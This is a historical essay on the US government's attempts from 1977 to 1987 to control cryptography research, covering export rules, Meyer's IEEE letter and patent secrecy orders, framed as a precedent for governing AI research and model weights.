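# The cryptography controversies of the 1970s to 1990s as a precedent for governing AI research

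## Cryptography before 1977 and the government's means of controlling it

The cryptography controversies were disputes in the United States over who could study, publish and sell methods of keeping messages secret. They began in 1977, when university researchers were starting to publish the kind of work that had until then been done by intelligence agencies. They mostly ended by 2000, when the government dropped most of its limits on exporting encryption software. In between, officials tried warnings, secrecy orders on patents, conditions on research grants, voluntary review of papers and export licences. People who write about artificial intelligence now cite the episode as a precedent, but they disagree about whether it shows that a government can restrain dangerous research.

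### Ciphers, keys and the trouble with sharing them

Cryptography is the design of methods that keep messages secret or prove who sent them. A cipher is one such method, a rule for turning readable text into gibberish and back. It usually combines a general procedure, which anyone may know, with a key, the secret setting that a pair of correspondents has chosen. In a simple cipher, the procedure might be to move every letter forward in the alphabet by some number of places, and the key would be that number. With a key of 3, ATTACK becomes DWWDFN. Cryptanalysis is the breaking of a cipher without the key, and breaking this one takes at most 25 guesses.

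Modern keys are strings of bits (ones and zeros), and each added bit doubles the number of keys an attacker must try. A 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion possible values and a 57-bit key has twice as many. The arithmetic favours the defender. The journalist and historian David Kahn, in *Cryptology Goes Public* (1979), reckoned that doubling the capacity of a cipher machine squares the number of trials a codebreaker has to make, so that codemakers can always stay ahead. (That holds for brute guessing. Real ciphers also fall to mathematical short cuts and to careless users.)

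One cipher, the one-time pad, is unbreakable even in theory. Its key is random and as long as all the messages it will ever protect. Kahn notes that spies and the Moscow–Washington hot line used it, but that it is impractical for almost everyone else because correspondents must first deliver all of that key to each other.

All conventional ciphers have a milder form of this problem. Sender and receiver use the same key, so they have to agree on it before the first message, and they can't send it over the line they are trying to protect. Embassies and armies could use couriers, but this was impractical for large numbers of computer users, since a private key for every pair among a thousand users would mean delivering 499,500 keys. Diffie and Hellman, of Stanford University, complained in *New Directions in Cryptography* (1976) that having to deliver keys in advance cancelled the benefits of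 communicating by computer. They proposed a way for strangers to agree on a secret key while an eavesdropper listens to everything they send.

The method uses remainders after division. Here it is with very small numbers, for two people conventionally named Alice and Bob.

1. Alice and Bob agree openly on a prime number, 23, and a base, 5.
2. Alice picks a secret number, 6. She works out 5 to the power 6, which is 15,625, divides by 23 and keeps the remainder, 8. She sends Bob the 8.
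3. Bob picks a secret number, 15. He raises 5 to the power 15, divides by 23 and gets a remainder of 19. He sends Alice the 19.
4. Alice raises Bob's 19 to her own secret power, 6, and divides by 23. The remainder is 2.
5. Bob raises Alice's 8 to his own secret power, 15, and divides by 23. The remainder is again 2.

The shared key is 2. Alice and Bob both get it because each has in effect raised 5 to the power 6 × 15. The eavesdropper has seen 23, 5, 8 and 19, and to get the key she must find which power of 5 leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 23. She needs to try only 22 powers because the prime is so small, but nobody has published a method that would let ordinary computers find the answer in a useful time when the prime is hundreds of digits long. Alice's and Bob's own calculations stay quick even with a prime of that size.

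In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology devised a full public-key cipher, called RSA after their initials. Each user publishes one key, which others use to encrypt messages to that user, and keeps a second key private to decrypt them. The user can also sign a message with the private key, and anyone can then use the public key to verify who sent it.

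British government cryptographers had already found much the same methods and kept them secret; the Americans published theirs.

### What the NSA was afraid of

The National Security Agency (NSA) had the most to lose of any agency. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), a paper for the National Academies, describes its two tasks as collecting and breaking other governments' messages and keeping anyone else from reading secret American ones. Until the 1970s the NSA had the field nearly to itself. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) describes a small commercial market for ciphers, with the most advanced techniques classified and largely confined to military, diplomatic and intelligence use. By Kahn's account, the people working on ciphers outside the agency were a few hundred hobbyists who solved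 cryptogram puzzles with pencil and paper.

The development of the Data Encryption Standard (DES) showed how the NSA's two tasks, breaking codes and making them, conflict. In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, the federal office for technical standards, asked for a cipher that civilian agencies and private firms could share. IBM submitted by far the best one, and the NSA advised on it. According to Kahn, the agency seems to have been divided. Its codebreakers wanted a cipher weak enough to solve when foreigners used it, while its codemakers wanted a strong one because Americans would rely on it. The resulting compromise strengthened one component but shortened the key from 128 bits in IBM's original version to 56. Outside scientists suspected a hidden trapdoor. The National Research Council later concluded that the short key clearly weakened the cipher, but that some of the NSA's other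 suggestions appeared to have protected it against a form of attack that few people knew about at the time.

Wallerstein lists three reasons why open research troubled the government. Foreign governments might adopt published ciphers that the NSA would have difficulty breaking. They might learn from the literature that the ciphers they already used were weak. And academics might accidentally discover the principles behind American codes and publish them.

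The age of the equipment made the last worry worse. Some encoding machines in American service in 1982 dated from shortly after the Second World War, and engineers kept old machines going with small modifications. The NSA was then working on codes and equipment meant to last through 2030. A theoretical advance published in a journal could cut years off the working life of such equipment, which could not be replaced quickly.

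Kahn doubted that foreign governments were so easily alarmed. Japan kept its principal diplomatic cipher in 1941 despite an unequivocal report that the United States had broken it, and the German navy kept its own systems through the war despite much suspicion. In 1960 two NSA employees defected to Moscow and named countries whose codes the agency was reading, and several of those countries changed nothing. These are good examples, but they bear only on the second worry. Kahn's reporting partly supports the first, because he thought that codebreaking was yielding less than it once had. But he attributed this to cheap electronics, which had allowed more countries to afford excellent cipher machines. If he was right, controls on academic papers could not have reversed the decline.

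Outsiders could not settle whether public cryptography posed a threat, because the NSA could hardly disclose which communications it was reading. In the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), members of Congress complained that academics then negotiating with the NSA had accepted "on faith" that there were threats, which nobody would specify.

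### The security argument on the other side

American business was coming to depend on electronic communication, and Wallerstein describes the fear that foreign agents could throw the economy into chaos by altering data in storage or in transit. Strong encryption in business was one defence. The National Security Agency wanted secrecy about cryptology on national security grounds, but too much secrecy could therefore damage national security as well.

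The threat of interception was real. IBM had devised the cipher behind DES because banks worried that thieves would tap the wire between a cash machine and the central computer and make the machine pay out the $20,000 it held on average. Telephone companies had been sending long-distance calls by microwave radio since 1950, and Kahn cites a study for the White House that put the cost of intercepting them at around $60,000. News stories reported that the Soviet Union was monitoring 100,000 calls a year in the Washington area alone. In February 1979 the White House directed officials to identify private information useful to an adversary and encourage its owners to protect it. Kahn calls the resulting programme the first time any government had advised the public about codes and ciphers. One part of the government was therefore urging firms to encrypt while another worried about who would become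 skilled at it.

Work of this kind, which has both civilian and military or harmful uses, is usually called dual-use research. Cryptography is a slightly unusual case because much of the harm the NSA feared from a good cipher was losing its own ability to eavesdrop, whereas a pathogen or an explosive does harm directly.

### Four means of control

By the end of the 1970s, the government had four ways to control cryptographic work, but none was well suited to a mathematician who wanted to publish a paper.

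Export law was the government's broadest means of control. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department administered, required a licence to export anything on the US Munitions List, which included speech scramblers and cryptographic devices alongside guns, ammunition and warships. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which covered goods with both civilian and military uses, overlapped with ITAR. ITAR covered not only hardware but also "technical data", which included unclassified information useful for designing or making a listed item, and it counted disclosure to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. Kahn took this to mean that anyone who published a paper or gave a conference talk on cryptology without permission was breaking the law. As far as he could tell, nobody had tested this in court. Buyers could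 also get around the hardware controls. Some manufacturers described delivering machines to the buyer's embassy in Washington, which sent them home by diplomatic pouch.

Export controls on papers and talks were open to challenge under the First Amendment to the Constitution, which protects free speech. American courts presume that prior restraint, a government bar on speech before publication, is unconstitutional, and requiring a licence for a scientific paper closely resembles one. In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that ITAR was unconstitutional insofar as it imposed a prior restraint on cryptographic ideas that private scientists had developed. It added that a rule requiring review before publication might survive if it had procedural safeguards and precisely drawn guidelines. In the same year a federal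 appeals court upheld the controls on technical data in a case about missile parts, but it did so by reading them narrowly, as covering data closely tied to specific items on the list. The Justice Department's opinion did not bind the NSA, whose lawyers disagreed with it, and the rules stayed in force. The House committee thought the vague wording of the rules was a greater danger to researchers than any known enforcement.

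Patent law gave the government harsher powers, but over fewer people. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office refers sensitive applications to the defence agencies. If the head of an agency believes that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the Commissioner of Patents must impose a secrecy order, and an inventor who then discloses the invention risks a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The Patent Office could do little except point out that the invention was already public. For two decades the number of orders in force stayed between 4,100 and 5,100, across all technologies. The committee found that no court had ever reviewed whether an order was appropriate. Inventors had a right to compensation, but the committee thought it "more illusory than real". They had made 29 claims since 1945, about one for every thousand orders that the armed services'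 patent board requested.

However, a secrecy order can only affect someone who applies for a patent. The NSA's director said of one disputed case that if the inventor had published in academic journals instead, there would have been no question of an order. Publishing meant giving up ownership of the idea, but academics mostly prefer to publish anyway. The NSA also had few orders of its own. By 1980, after a clear-out, it had seven in force, six of them on inventions from the 1930s.

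Funding was a milder means of control, since an agency that pays for research can reject a proposal or insist on seeing the results first. But it was the National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian agency, and not the NSA that funded university work on cryptography, and the NSF encouraged and sometimes required its grantees to publish. In 1975 one grantee asked whether the NSA had sole authority to fund the subject, and the NSF's lawyers found no basis for the idea. Five years later the House committee could find no law, policy or regulation supporting the NSA's claims to authority over such research. That left the NSA with persuasion, and its director, Admiral Bobby Inman, would soon campaign for researchers to let the agency see their papers before publication.

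Classification, the system of marking information "Secret" or "Confidential", was the most powerful of the four means where it applied, since disclosing classified information about codes could bring ten years in prison. But it hardly applied to private work. Under President Carter's executive order of 1978, the government could not classify the product of non-government research, such as a cipher devised by a professor, unless the research drew on classified information or the government acquired a proprietary interest in the product.

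### The atomic exception

Nuclear physicists, by contrast, were subject to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created a category of Restricted Data covering all data on making or using atomic weapons and on producing the material that goes into them. Such information is "born secret", meaning that it is classified from the moment anyone conceives it, even a private citizen who has never seen a government document, and stays classified until officials release it. Other information is classified only if an official decides it should be.

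Whether the Constitution allows the born-secret rule is still an open question. The government came closest to a victory for the rule in 1979, when it won a temporary injunction stopping *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although the author had relied on publicly available sources. A newspaper then published similar information, the injunction lapsed and the government dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled.

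Cryptography had no rule like the one that made atomic data classified from the moment of creation. The House committee found "no shred of evidence" that private ideas in the field were born classified. But it warned that if Congress did not act, cryptographic information might acquire the same status as atomic data through regulation or by agreement. Kahn had heard a rumour that Inman wanted a law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act.

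### Why writers on AI cite this history

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) made an early and influential comparison between AI and cryptography in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by researchers from universities, AI laboratories and civil society groups. They noted that both run on general-purpose hardware, consist of algorithms rather than physical objects, have a very wide range of legitimate uses, and can protect as well as harm. They thought the default controls on AI might therefore come to resemble those that governments had applied to cryptography. But they counted the attempts to regulate cryptographic algorithms through export controls among the examples of poor regulation, and called a repeat "a path we should avoid, or at least take very cautiously".

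The comparison applies most strongly to model weights, the numbers an AI model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model without its developer's help or permission. Open weights are weights the developer has published for anyone to download. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on export controls for advanced AI, draws the usual lesson from the 1990s that such controls work poorly on software that people can easily copy, and argues that open weights pose the same problem. It also counts the movement of skilled people between countries as a second way around the controls. The 2018 prediction came partly true in January 2025, when the Commerce Department placed the unpublished weights of the most advanced models under export control. A new administration rescinded the rule that May, before its main obligations took effect.

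Others see this history as support for restricting AI research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty, with commentary, that would ban research likely to lead to superhuman AI. The commentary lists ITAR and the Invention Secrecy Act among existing American laws that a government might use to contain such research. It also cites the born-secret rule as a precedent, while acknowledging that the rule's constitutionality is unresolved. It says that ITAR was used until 1996 to prevent the private sector from developing and using cryptography more broadly. That claim is too strong, because ITAR governed exports, and DES spread widely through commerce inside the United States. By 1986 the NSA had certified more than 400 products that used it.

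## The 1977 letter warning researchers about export law

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the professional society that had published Diffie and Hellman's paper the year before. He pointed out that groups within the society were publishing and exporting articles on encryption, a subject covered by ITAR. The IEEE was due to hold a symposium at Cornell University that October, with several papers on cryptography, and Meyer warned that the speakers and the society might face prosecution. According to Pierce (1984), in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, Meyer told the IEEE that it needed licences from the State Department before the symposium took place.

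Meyer signed as a member of the society and gave only his home address. He turned out to be an employee of the NSA.

E. K. Gannett, the secretary of the IEEE's publications board, sent the letter to members of the society's Information Theory Group. He added no comment, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978), a short public summary of a classified inquiry. Reporters obtained copies, named Meyer's employer in their stories, and suggested that the NSA was trying to frighten academics away from the subject. The agency did dislike the Stanford work. It accepted that Diffie and Hellman had seen no classified material, but according to one of its internal histories, it still regarded their technique as classified.

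After some deliberation, the IEEE went ahead with the session on 10 October, which Stanford's Center for Internet and Society has described. The researchers at the centre of the dispute were Martin Hellman, then an associate professor, and two of his students, Steve Pohlig and Ralph Merkle. Wallerstein reports that faculty advisers presented some of the graduate students' papers so that the universities would stand behind the speakers legally. Presumably, a professor charged by the government could count on his university's lawyers much more than a student could. The government took no action against anyone.

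### Could a conference talk be an export?

Meyer's reading of the law was alarming, but it had some basis in the regulations. The House Committee on Government Operations noted in 1980 that the rule counting disclosure to foreigners inside the United States as an export mentioned "participation in briefings and symposia". The definition of technical data included any technology that advanced the state of the art in an area of significant military use, and academics usually present work at conferences that is meant to advance the state of the art.

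ITAR exempted published information, meaning anything on sale at newsstands, available by subscription or free to read in a public library. A contractor's paper for the Commerce Department's telecommunications office explained that ITAR stopped applying to unclassified information once someone had published it in the United States, but that publishing it could itself be a violation. A footnote in the rules put the burden of getting approval on the person who wanted to publish. Researchers therefore could not be certain that they were allowed to publish their work.

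Researchers had reason to be wary of Meyer's advice to apply for a licence to speak about their work. The State Department's Office of Munitions Control sent cryptographic applications to the NSA, Meyer's employer, for a technical evaluation, and considered foreign policy only once the NSA had approved. The department could also refuse or revoke a licence without notice whenever it thought this advisable for world peace, national security or foreign policy.

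Officials had made similar claims before, under a different law. In the 1950s the Commerce Department required American scientists who mailed unclassified findings to friends abroad to stamp the correspondence "Export license not required". It relaxed the rules in stages after complaints from Congress, and by 1958 scientists could use any class of mail.

### Did the NSA send the letter?

The Senate committee took up this question in late 1977, along with other complaints about the NSA's treatment of researchers. Its staff interviewed scientists, engineers and officials, and went through more than 200 pages of documents. In April 1978 the committee concluded that Meyer had written "solely" on his own initiative as an IEEE member, and that no NSA official had prompted him. It also rejected a story that a university had taken published material off its library shelves under pressure from the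 agency. (The same summary cleared the NSA of tampering with DES.)

The finding may well be right, but outsiders could do little to check it. The study behind it was secret, so the four-page public summary gave no evidence about Meyer. The home address on the letter is also inconclusive, because both someone acting on his own and an agency that wanted to be able to deny the letter would have used one.

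Later accounts are slightly guarded about whether the NSA authorised the letter. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes an NSA employee who "unofficially" informed the IEEE of a possible violation. Pierce, citing testimony by Admiral Inman, the NSA's director, writes that the letter "apparently" lacked formal authorisation. Inman had refused to discuss the letter in his first press interview, in October 1978. In a speech three months later, he cited the Senate's finding to defend the agency and said the claim that it had used ITAR to suppress scholarly work was baseless.

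The House committee looked at the same period and was more suspicious. It observed that in the same month the Senate cleared the government of harassing computer security researchers, the NSA imposed a secrecy order on a professor's cipher device. This is a fair objection to the general finding of no harassment, but it isn't evidence about who was behind Meyer's letter.

Whether Meyer was acting alone mattered less to the letter's recipients than it might seem, because the rules he cited were real and nobody with authority had told the researchers that he was wrong. The Senate committee conceded that vague regulations had created an uncertainty "not conducive to creative scholarly work" and asked Congress to clarify the government's role.

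### The Justice Department's opinion

The following month the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel addressed an opinion to Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser. *Constitutionality Under the First Amendment of ITAR Restrictions on Public Cryptography* considered whether the government could require a licence before scientists disclosed their own cryptographic ideas. The question concerned private work, which a 1984 opinion from the same office describes as information that scientists and mathematicians had developed without government supervision or support. Someone working on a defence contract would have been in a different position.

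The objection was based on the difference between licensing speech and punishing it afterwards. When the government prosecutes somebody for a disclosure, it has to prove its case, and the public can read what he said in the meantime. Under a licensing scheme, the speaker must ask first, and an official can silence him by refusing or delaying. This is why American courts are so hostile to prior restraint.

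The opinion found ITAR unconstitutional on this ground, but left room for a review of papers with proper safeguards and precise guidelines. ITAR fell far short of this, and its grounds for refusal, such as world peace, could cover almost anything. Six years later, Pierce reached the same conclusion about the rules, stressing that nothing in ITAR required a court to review the government's decision. He did not think national security excused this defect, mainly because it was doubtful that Congress had ever authorised such restraints. He wanted Congress to replace the ITAR restraints with a limited system of prepublication review.

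The Defense Department's lawyers sided with the NSA's in rejecting the opinion. Inman told the House subcommittee in March 1980 that he had argued "very strongly" against it at the time, and that he did not think ITAR was unconstitutionally vague. He said that one hires lawyers "to give you opinions that will support the positions you have taken", and he thought both sides of the dispute had done so.

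Inman could also cite *United States v. Edler Industries*, a 1978 case about missile parts. The defendants, appealing against convictions for exporting technical data without a licence, argued that the First Amendment protected the data. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit called this a "colorable claim", meaning one substantial enough to deserve an answer. It avoided deciding how far the protection went by reading the rules narrowly, as covering only information significantly related to specific items on the Munitions List.

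How much this helped the NSA depends on whether a cipher is more like a missile blueprint or a theorem. In August 1978, after the *Edler* decision, the Justice Department reaffirmed its opinion in a letter to the White House science office. It accepted that the ruling was useful for "blueprints and similar types of technical data", but said the ruling neither resolved the problem of cryptographic ideas nor removed the need to re-examine ITAR. One of the department's lawyers later told the subcommittee that *Edler* had narrowed the rule so much that the government still had to work out how to regulate dangerous cryptographic information outside it.

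*Edler*'s test is hard to apply to cryptography, because cipher machines were on the Munitions List and a cipher is the main part of one. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, told the subcommittee that in his field there was often little difference between theory and application. He said microprocessors had made it trivial to turn a theoretical procedure into an encryption machine. If he was right, reading the rules narrowly protects a cryptographer less than it protects, say, an aerodynamicist, whose equations take much more work to turn into a missile.

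Meanwhile, the researchers whom the opinion concerned did not know about it. The Justice Department did not publish it, and Press treated it as confidential advice given before a decision. It came out only in February 1980, when the House subcommittee questioned Justice Department witnesses about it, declared it a public document and printed it with the hearings. By mid-September, the academics negotiating with the NSA over reviewing papers had still not received copies, and the committee complained that the other parties had had the information for more than two years.

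This seems to me the least defensible part of the episode, whoever was behind Meyer's letter.

For twenty-one months, the government's lawyers believed the rule was unconstitutional as applied to private research, but anyone who looked it up would have had to assume it was in force.

### The clarification of February 1980

In his January 1979 speech, Inman acknowledged that the rules were ambiguous and said that the NSA had taken the lead in getting them clarified. He also said that, to his knowledge, there were "no limitations whatsoever" on publishing private cryptographic work within the United States. This contradicted the interpretation that had worried researchers, but he went on to say that uncontrolled publication was dangerous and that the government had too little power over it.

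The State Department clarified the rules in February 1980, in Munitions Control Newsletter No. 80. It said that publishing data within the United States did not require approval, and that the troublesome footnote "does not establish a prepublication review requirement". General mathematics and basic theoretical research were also outside the rules. But the controls did cover "algorithms and other procedures purporting to have advanced cryptologic application", a phrase that could describe many cryptographers' work. Academic presentations, and even informal discussions, still needed prior approval if they disclosed technical data to foreign nationals. The department offered quick opinions to anyone who was unsure.

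The newsletter exempted journal articles but left conference talks restricted, as Meyer had said they were. A researcher could send an unpublished cipher to an American journal without asking, but would need permission to explain it to an audience that included a foreign visitor. There is a rationale for treating the two differently. In a report to Congress early that year, the Commerce Department argued that merely making technical data available transfers technology poorly, because the recipients usually need contact with people who know how to use it. This is plausible for manufacturing, where much of the skill is never written down, but less plausible for a cipher, which a competent reader can program from the paper.

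The House committee said the newsletter "seems to clarify little". The State Department sent it to about 1,200 registered manufacturers and exporters, but the academics negotiating with the NSA got copies only in May. By September the Office of Munitions Control knew of no significant comment on the newsletter and had issued no licences that year for exporting cryptologic technical data. The committee recommended that the department rewrite ITAR to meet the Justice Department's objections.

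In the same month, the Commerce Department intervened in a scientific meeting under its own export rules. It told the organisers of a conference in Santa Barbara on bubble memories, a new kind of computer storage, to withdraw their invitations to Soviet, East European and Chinese scientists. The president of the sponsoring society understood that a violation could bring a $10,000 fine and a year in prison, and he sent cables withdrawing the invitations. The Chinese were already on their way, and the department let them in on the first day on condition that speakers kept to published data or general trends and that all the foreign scientists signed a pledge not to pass unpublished information to anyone from the Eastern bloc.

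A May 1980 bill in Congress would have gone further by letting the Secretary of Defense forbid the publication of information about items on the Munitions List, to rule out any chance of unauthorised export. The House committee called this the *reductio ad absurdum* of export control. The courts did not consider how ITAR applied to cryptographic ideas until the 1990s, in lawsuits over encryption software.

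### What the letter achieved

The letter failed to stop the Cornell papers, and it probably backfired by turning a technical meeting into national news. Foley (2019), in *Regulating Contested Reality*, describes how Hellman and his colleagues realised that they had "a political problem" that technical argument would not solve, took their complaints to the press, and found considerable support for free speech. In her view, the NSA could not withstand the outcry because it had no statute to rely on, unlike the officials in charge of atomic secrets.

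Foley adds that the question of academic research seemed to be settled in the academics' favour within a few years. This is about right as a description of what researchers could do in practice, but the law was less settled. The State Department still claimed authority over talks, and Pierce wrote in 1984 that ITAR still contained an unconstitutional restraint on publication.

Pierce says that the letter "sent a chill through the conference". The clearest sign of this is that some students had to watch their advisers present the students' research. Any wider effect is hard to measure because nobody records the papers that people decide not to write. In its report to Congress, the Commerce Department warned that scientists who feared censorship might avoid sensitive subjects or hesitate to publish without first consulting officials, and it recommended against monitoring publications.

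The vagueness of the export rules was useful to the government in some ways. In a January 1980 report for the Defense Department, a consultant concluded that strict enforcement against academics would alienate them and would probably be unworkable. The consultant suggested seeking their voluntary cooperation instead, while reminding them that penalties existed and that enforcement might tighten if they did not cooperate. Meyer had already given researchers such a reminder in his letter, but without asking for their cooperation.

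Private requests seem to have worked better than the threat of prosecution. Cipher Deavours, a mathematician and an editor of the journal *Cryptologia*, told the House subcommittee in 1980 that NSA officials had kept three articles from being published in the journal's first three years. Robert Morris of Bell Labs withdrew an accepted paper on breaking an obsolete cipher machine, evidently after a visit from the agency. Scientists at Sandia Laboratories withdrew their offer of a paper on prime numbers connected with RSA after someone put pressure on their superiors. The third paper was Deavours's own, a hundred pages on how the Poles had solved the German Enigma machine before the Second World War. He sent it to the NSA himself, and about three months later someone phoned to ask him not to publish it because "it would hurt us". Deavours said he was willing to hold the paper back, "but I wanted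 a decent reason". This is one editor's account, and he knew two of the cases at second hand, though he was not hostile to the agency.

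## Secrecy orders on inventors, 1978 and 1987

The government never carried out the threat in Meyer's letter. But in April 1978, nine months after he wrote it, the NSA had the Patent Office order two groups of private inventors to keep their devices secret. There were doubts about export law, but the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 plainly gave the agency this power.

### How an order works

Under the Act, if a government agency has a property interest in an invention, only that agency may ask for a secrecy order. For other inventions, Patent Office examiners compare each application with lists of sensitive technologies and show possible matches to the defence agencies. If one of those agencies asks for an order, the Patent Office must issue it, and an inventor who then reveals the invention risks a fine and prison.

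According to the House Committee on Government Operations, the Patent Office received 107,409 applications in fiscal 1979, showed 4,829 of them to the defence agencies and issued 243 secrecy orders. Of these, 200 covered applications that already bore classification markings when they arrived, so the applicants had reason to expect an order. Orders on private inventors, whom the armed services' patent board called "John Does", came from the remaining 43.

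A secrecy order lasts a year, and the agency can renew it. For almost three decades agencies did not have to renew their orders, because orders stayed in force during a national emergency and the one President Truman declared in 1950 had never formally ended. When that emergency lapsed, the agencies had to justify each old order separately. They renewed 3,300, compared with 4,109 in force at the start of 1978.

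An inventor who objected had to petition the agency behind the order before he could appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Only three appeals had reached the Commerce Department since 1958, and each time the order had ended before the Secretary ruled. The Patent Office held that an order covered the invention and stayed in force even if the inventor withdrew the application. However, a Justice Department witness said in 1980 that the government had never prosecuted anyone under the Act's penalty clause.

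Of the 29 compensation claims since 1945, the Defense Department had denied ten and settled eight, five of those only after the inventor sued. The defence agencies thought an inventor suffered no loss if the government was the only intended customer and chose not to use the invention. An inventor with civilian customers in mind had to show what his idea was worth without telling possible buyers what it was. In the 1950s, David Pelton Moore was negotiating financing from the United Mine Workers for a rubber-based explosive. He testified that a secrecy order "totally ended" the union's interest. The order lasted a year, and he never learned which agency had wanted it. Large companies had the money to wait for compensation. General Electric collected $400,000 in 1977, partly for the government's use of a radar invention that had been under a secrecy order until 1945.

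### George Davida's cipher device

Davida, the Wisconsin computer scientist who later testified about the export rules, had designed a cipher device to protect computers from intruders. The National Science Foundation had supported his research. As was usual at his university, he signed the patent rights over to the Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation, which applied for a patent in October 1977. The secrecy order came on 21 April 1978. Davida first heard of it in a telephone call that several students waiting in his office overheard.

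The order allowed Davida to discuss the device only with federal agents. It gave no reason, end date or method of appeal. He also had to report the names of everyone to whom he had sent his technical report, which was awkward because the departmental secretary might have sent it to anyone who asked. He had also put some of the material in a grant proposal. He did not want to draw colleagues into the order, and he worried that he would have to prove he was not the source of any leak.

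His chancellor, Werner Baum, wrote to the director of the NSF for help. Before the director could reply, the *Milwaukee Sentinel* broke the story, the *New York Times* picked it up, and within days it was running nationwide. On 15 June, eight weeks after the order, Davida received a one-paragraph document rescinding it.

Inman called the order a bureaucratic error. He said that the material had already appeared in the open literature and that middle managers had been able to request an order without anyone senior checking. But Congress had given the decision to the head of the agency, and the House committee wrote that an unjustified order "cannot be excused as a well-meaning mid-level blunder".

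The committee also doubted that the NSA should have been reviewing the application. It reasoned that if the NSF had a property interest in work it had paid for, only the NSF could have asked for secrecy. This argument is good if a research grant creates such an interest, but the committee conceded that neither Congress nor the courts had settled how small an interest would count.

### Carl Nicolai's voice scrambler

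Nicolai and his co-inventors had applied for a patent on 20 October 1977. Their device scrambled speech to keep radio and telephone conversations private, and they thought it could do this for much less money than scramblers already on sale. The NSA obtained a secrecy order on it at about the same time as Davida's. Nicolai accused the agency of a general plan to limit Americans' privacy. The Patent Office lifted the order on 11 October 1978, and the inventors got their patent in February 1980.

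Inman had approved this order himself, so he could not blame middle managers this time. His reviewers had disagreed about whether the scrambler was a threat, and he told the journal *Science* that in cases of uncertainty "we should err on the side of national security". He said they had reviewed it under a new procedure, which he had introduced after the publicity over Davida. His account is hard to reconcile with the committee's dates, which put the two orders on about the same day. Perhaps the senior reviewers were considering whether to keep an order already in place.

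Either way, the case weakens the explanation that the trouble came from junior staff making decisions. The head of the agency had taken personal responsibility, as the law intended, and the order still lasted less than six months. Inman told the House subcommittee that he had heard from the inventors' lawyer and their publicist on the same day. He complained that the NSA had given the scrambler a fair amount of free marketing, because customers would assume that a device the agency wanted to suppress must be good.

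### Inman's defence

Inman thought the agency had received a "bum rap" over academic freedom. In his view, patent applicants have shown that they intend to share their information only for profit, which is their right. Davida's case prompted his remark that publishing in journals would have avoided an order.

The committee answered in a footnote that people also seek patents for other reasons. Goodyear, the tyre company, had just promised the public free use of any patents it obtained on a way to destroy PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals. Davida pointed out that most of the profit from his patent would have gone to the university. He argued that such income enhances academic freedom because a university with its own research money depends less on outside funders.

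A more basic objection is that a patent is a form of publication. The inventor got 17 years of exclusive use in exchange for disclosing how the invention worked, and applicants could ordinarily publish even before the patent was granted. Davida's application was therefore poor evidence that he wanted to keep his methods from other researchers.

Inman was right, though, when he said in January 1979 that the Act's usefulness to the NSA was "very limited", because it applied only to people seeking patents and had no effect on inventions that were already public.

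After 1978, the NSA could request a secrecy order only if a board of its most senior employees agreed. The agency also reviewed its old orders and rescinded 62 in a single year. Seven orders from before the review were still in force in 1980, so the NSA must once have had at least 69. Four of the seven covered cipher machines by William Friedman, the leading American codebreaker of his generation. Two of his other inventions were so sensitive that the Army had decided in 1937 not to file patent applications for them.

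### The order on Feige, Fiat and Shamir

The NSA's new board had no say over requests from other agencies. In July 1986 Uriel Feige, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir (a co-inventor of RSA), all of the Weizmann Institute in Israel, applied for an American patent on a method of proving one's identity. *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* (Landau, 1988) explains the method and what happened to it.

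A person who proves her identity with a password has to reveal it, and anyone who receives or overhears it can then impersonate her. In the new method, Alice convinces Bob that she knows a secret number without sending it. In a simplified version with small numbers, they keep only remainders after division by 77.

1. Alice's secret is 10. She publishes its square, 100, which leaves a remainder of 23.
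2. She picks a fresh random number, 4, and sends Bob its square, 16.
3. Bob tosses a coin. If it lands heads, he asks for the random number. If it lands tails, he asks for the random number multiplied by the secret.
4. On heads Alice sends 4, and Bob checks that its square is 16. On tails she sends 40. Bob squares it to get 1,600, which leaves 60, and checks this against 16 × 23, or 368, which also leaves 60.

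An impostor can prepare for heads or for tails but not both, because anyone who could answer both questions could divide one answer by the other and obtain the secret. An impostor therefore has an even chance of failing each round and about one chance in a million of surviving twenty. Bob learns nothing he could use to impersonate Alice, since each round shows him either a random number or the secret disguised by one. Working out the secret from the published 23 is as hard as factoring 77 into 7 and 11. The real scheme used numbers of about 150 digits, which were too large to factor in the 1980s. Landau reports that the scheme was around a hundred times faster than those based on RSA, and a chip on a plastic card could run it.

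On 6 January 1987, three days before its six months to respond ran out, the Patent Office imposed a secrecy order at the Army's request. The inventors had to warn every American to whom they had disclosed the research about the fine and the prison term. They also had to give the Patent Office the names of all foreigners who had heard about the research.

By then they had spent a summer giving talks at universities in Israel, Europe and the United States. They had also presented the work at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Berkeley and at a cryptography conference in Santa Barbara, and had submitted a paper for a computing conference in New York that May. Foreigners in those audiences had already heard the idea, so the order's main practical effect would have been to stop Americans from discussing an Israeli idea that people in other countries could discuss freely.

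Shamir wrote to the organisers of the New York conference to say that they were supposed to destroy their copies of the paper and to ask what he should do. The organisers told colleagues, and scientists at Bell Labs and a *New York Times* reporter made telephone calls, several of them to the NSA. The order was withdrawn within two days, though nobody officially told Shamir for another month and a half. He gave his talk on 26 May to about three hundred people and thanked "the NSA guys" for their help behind the scenes.

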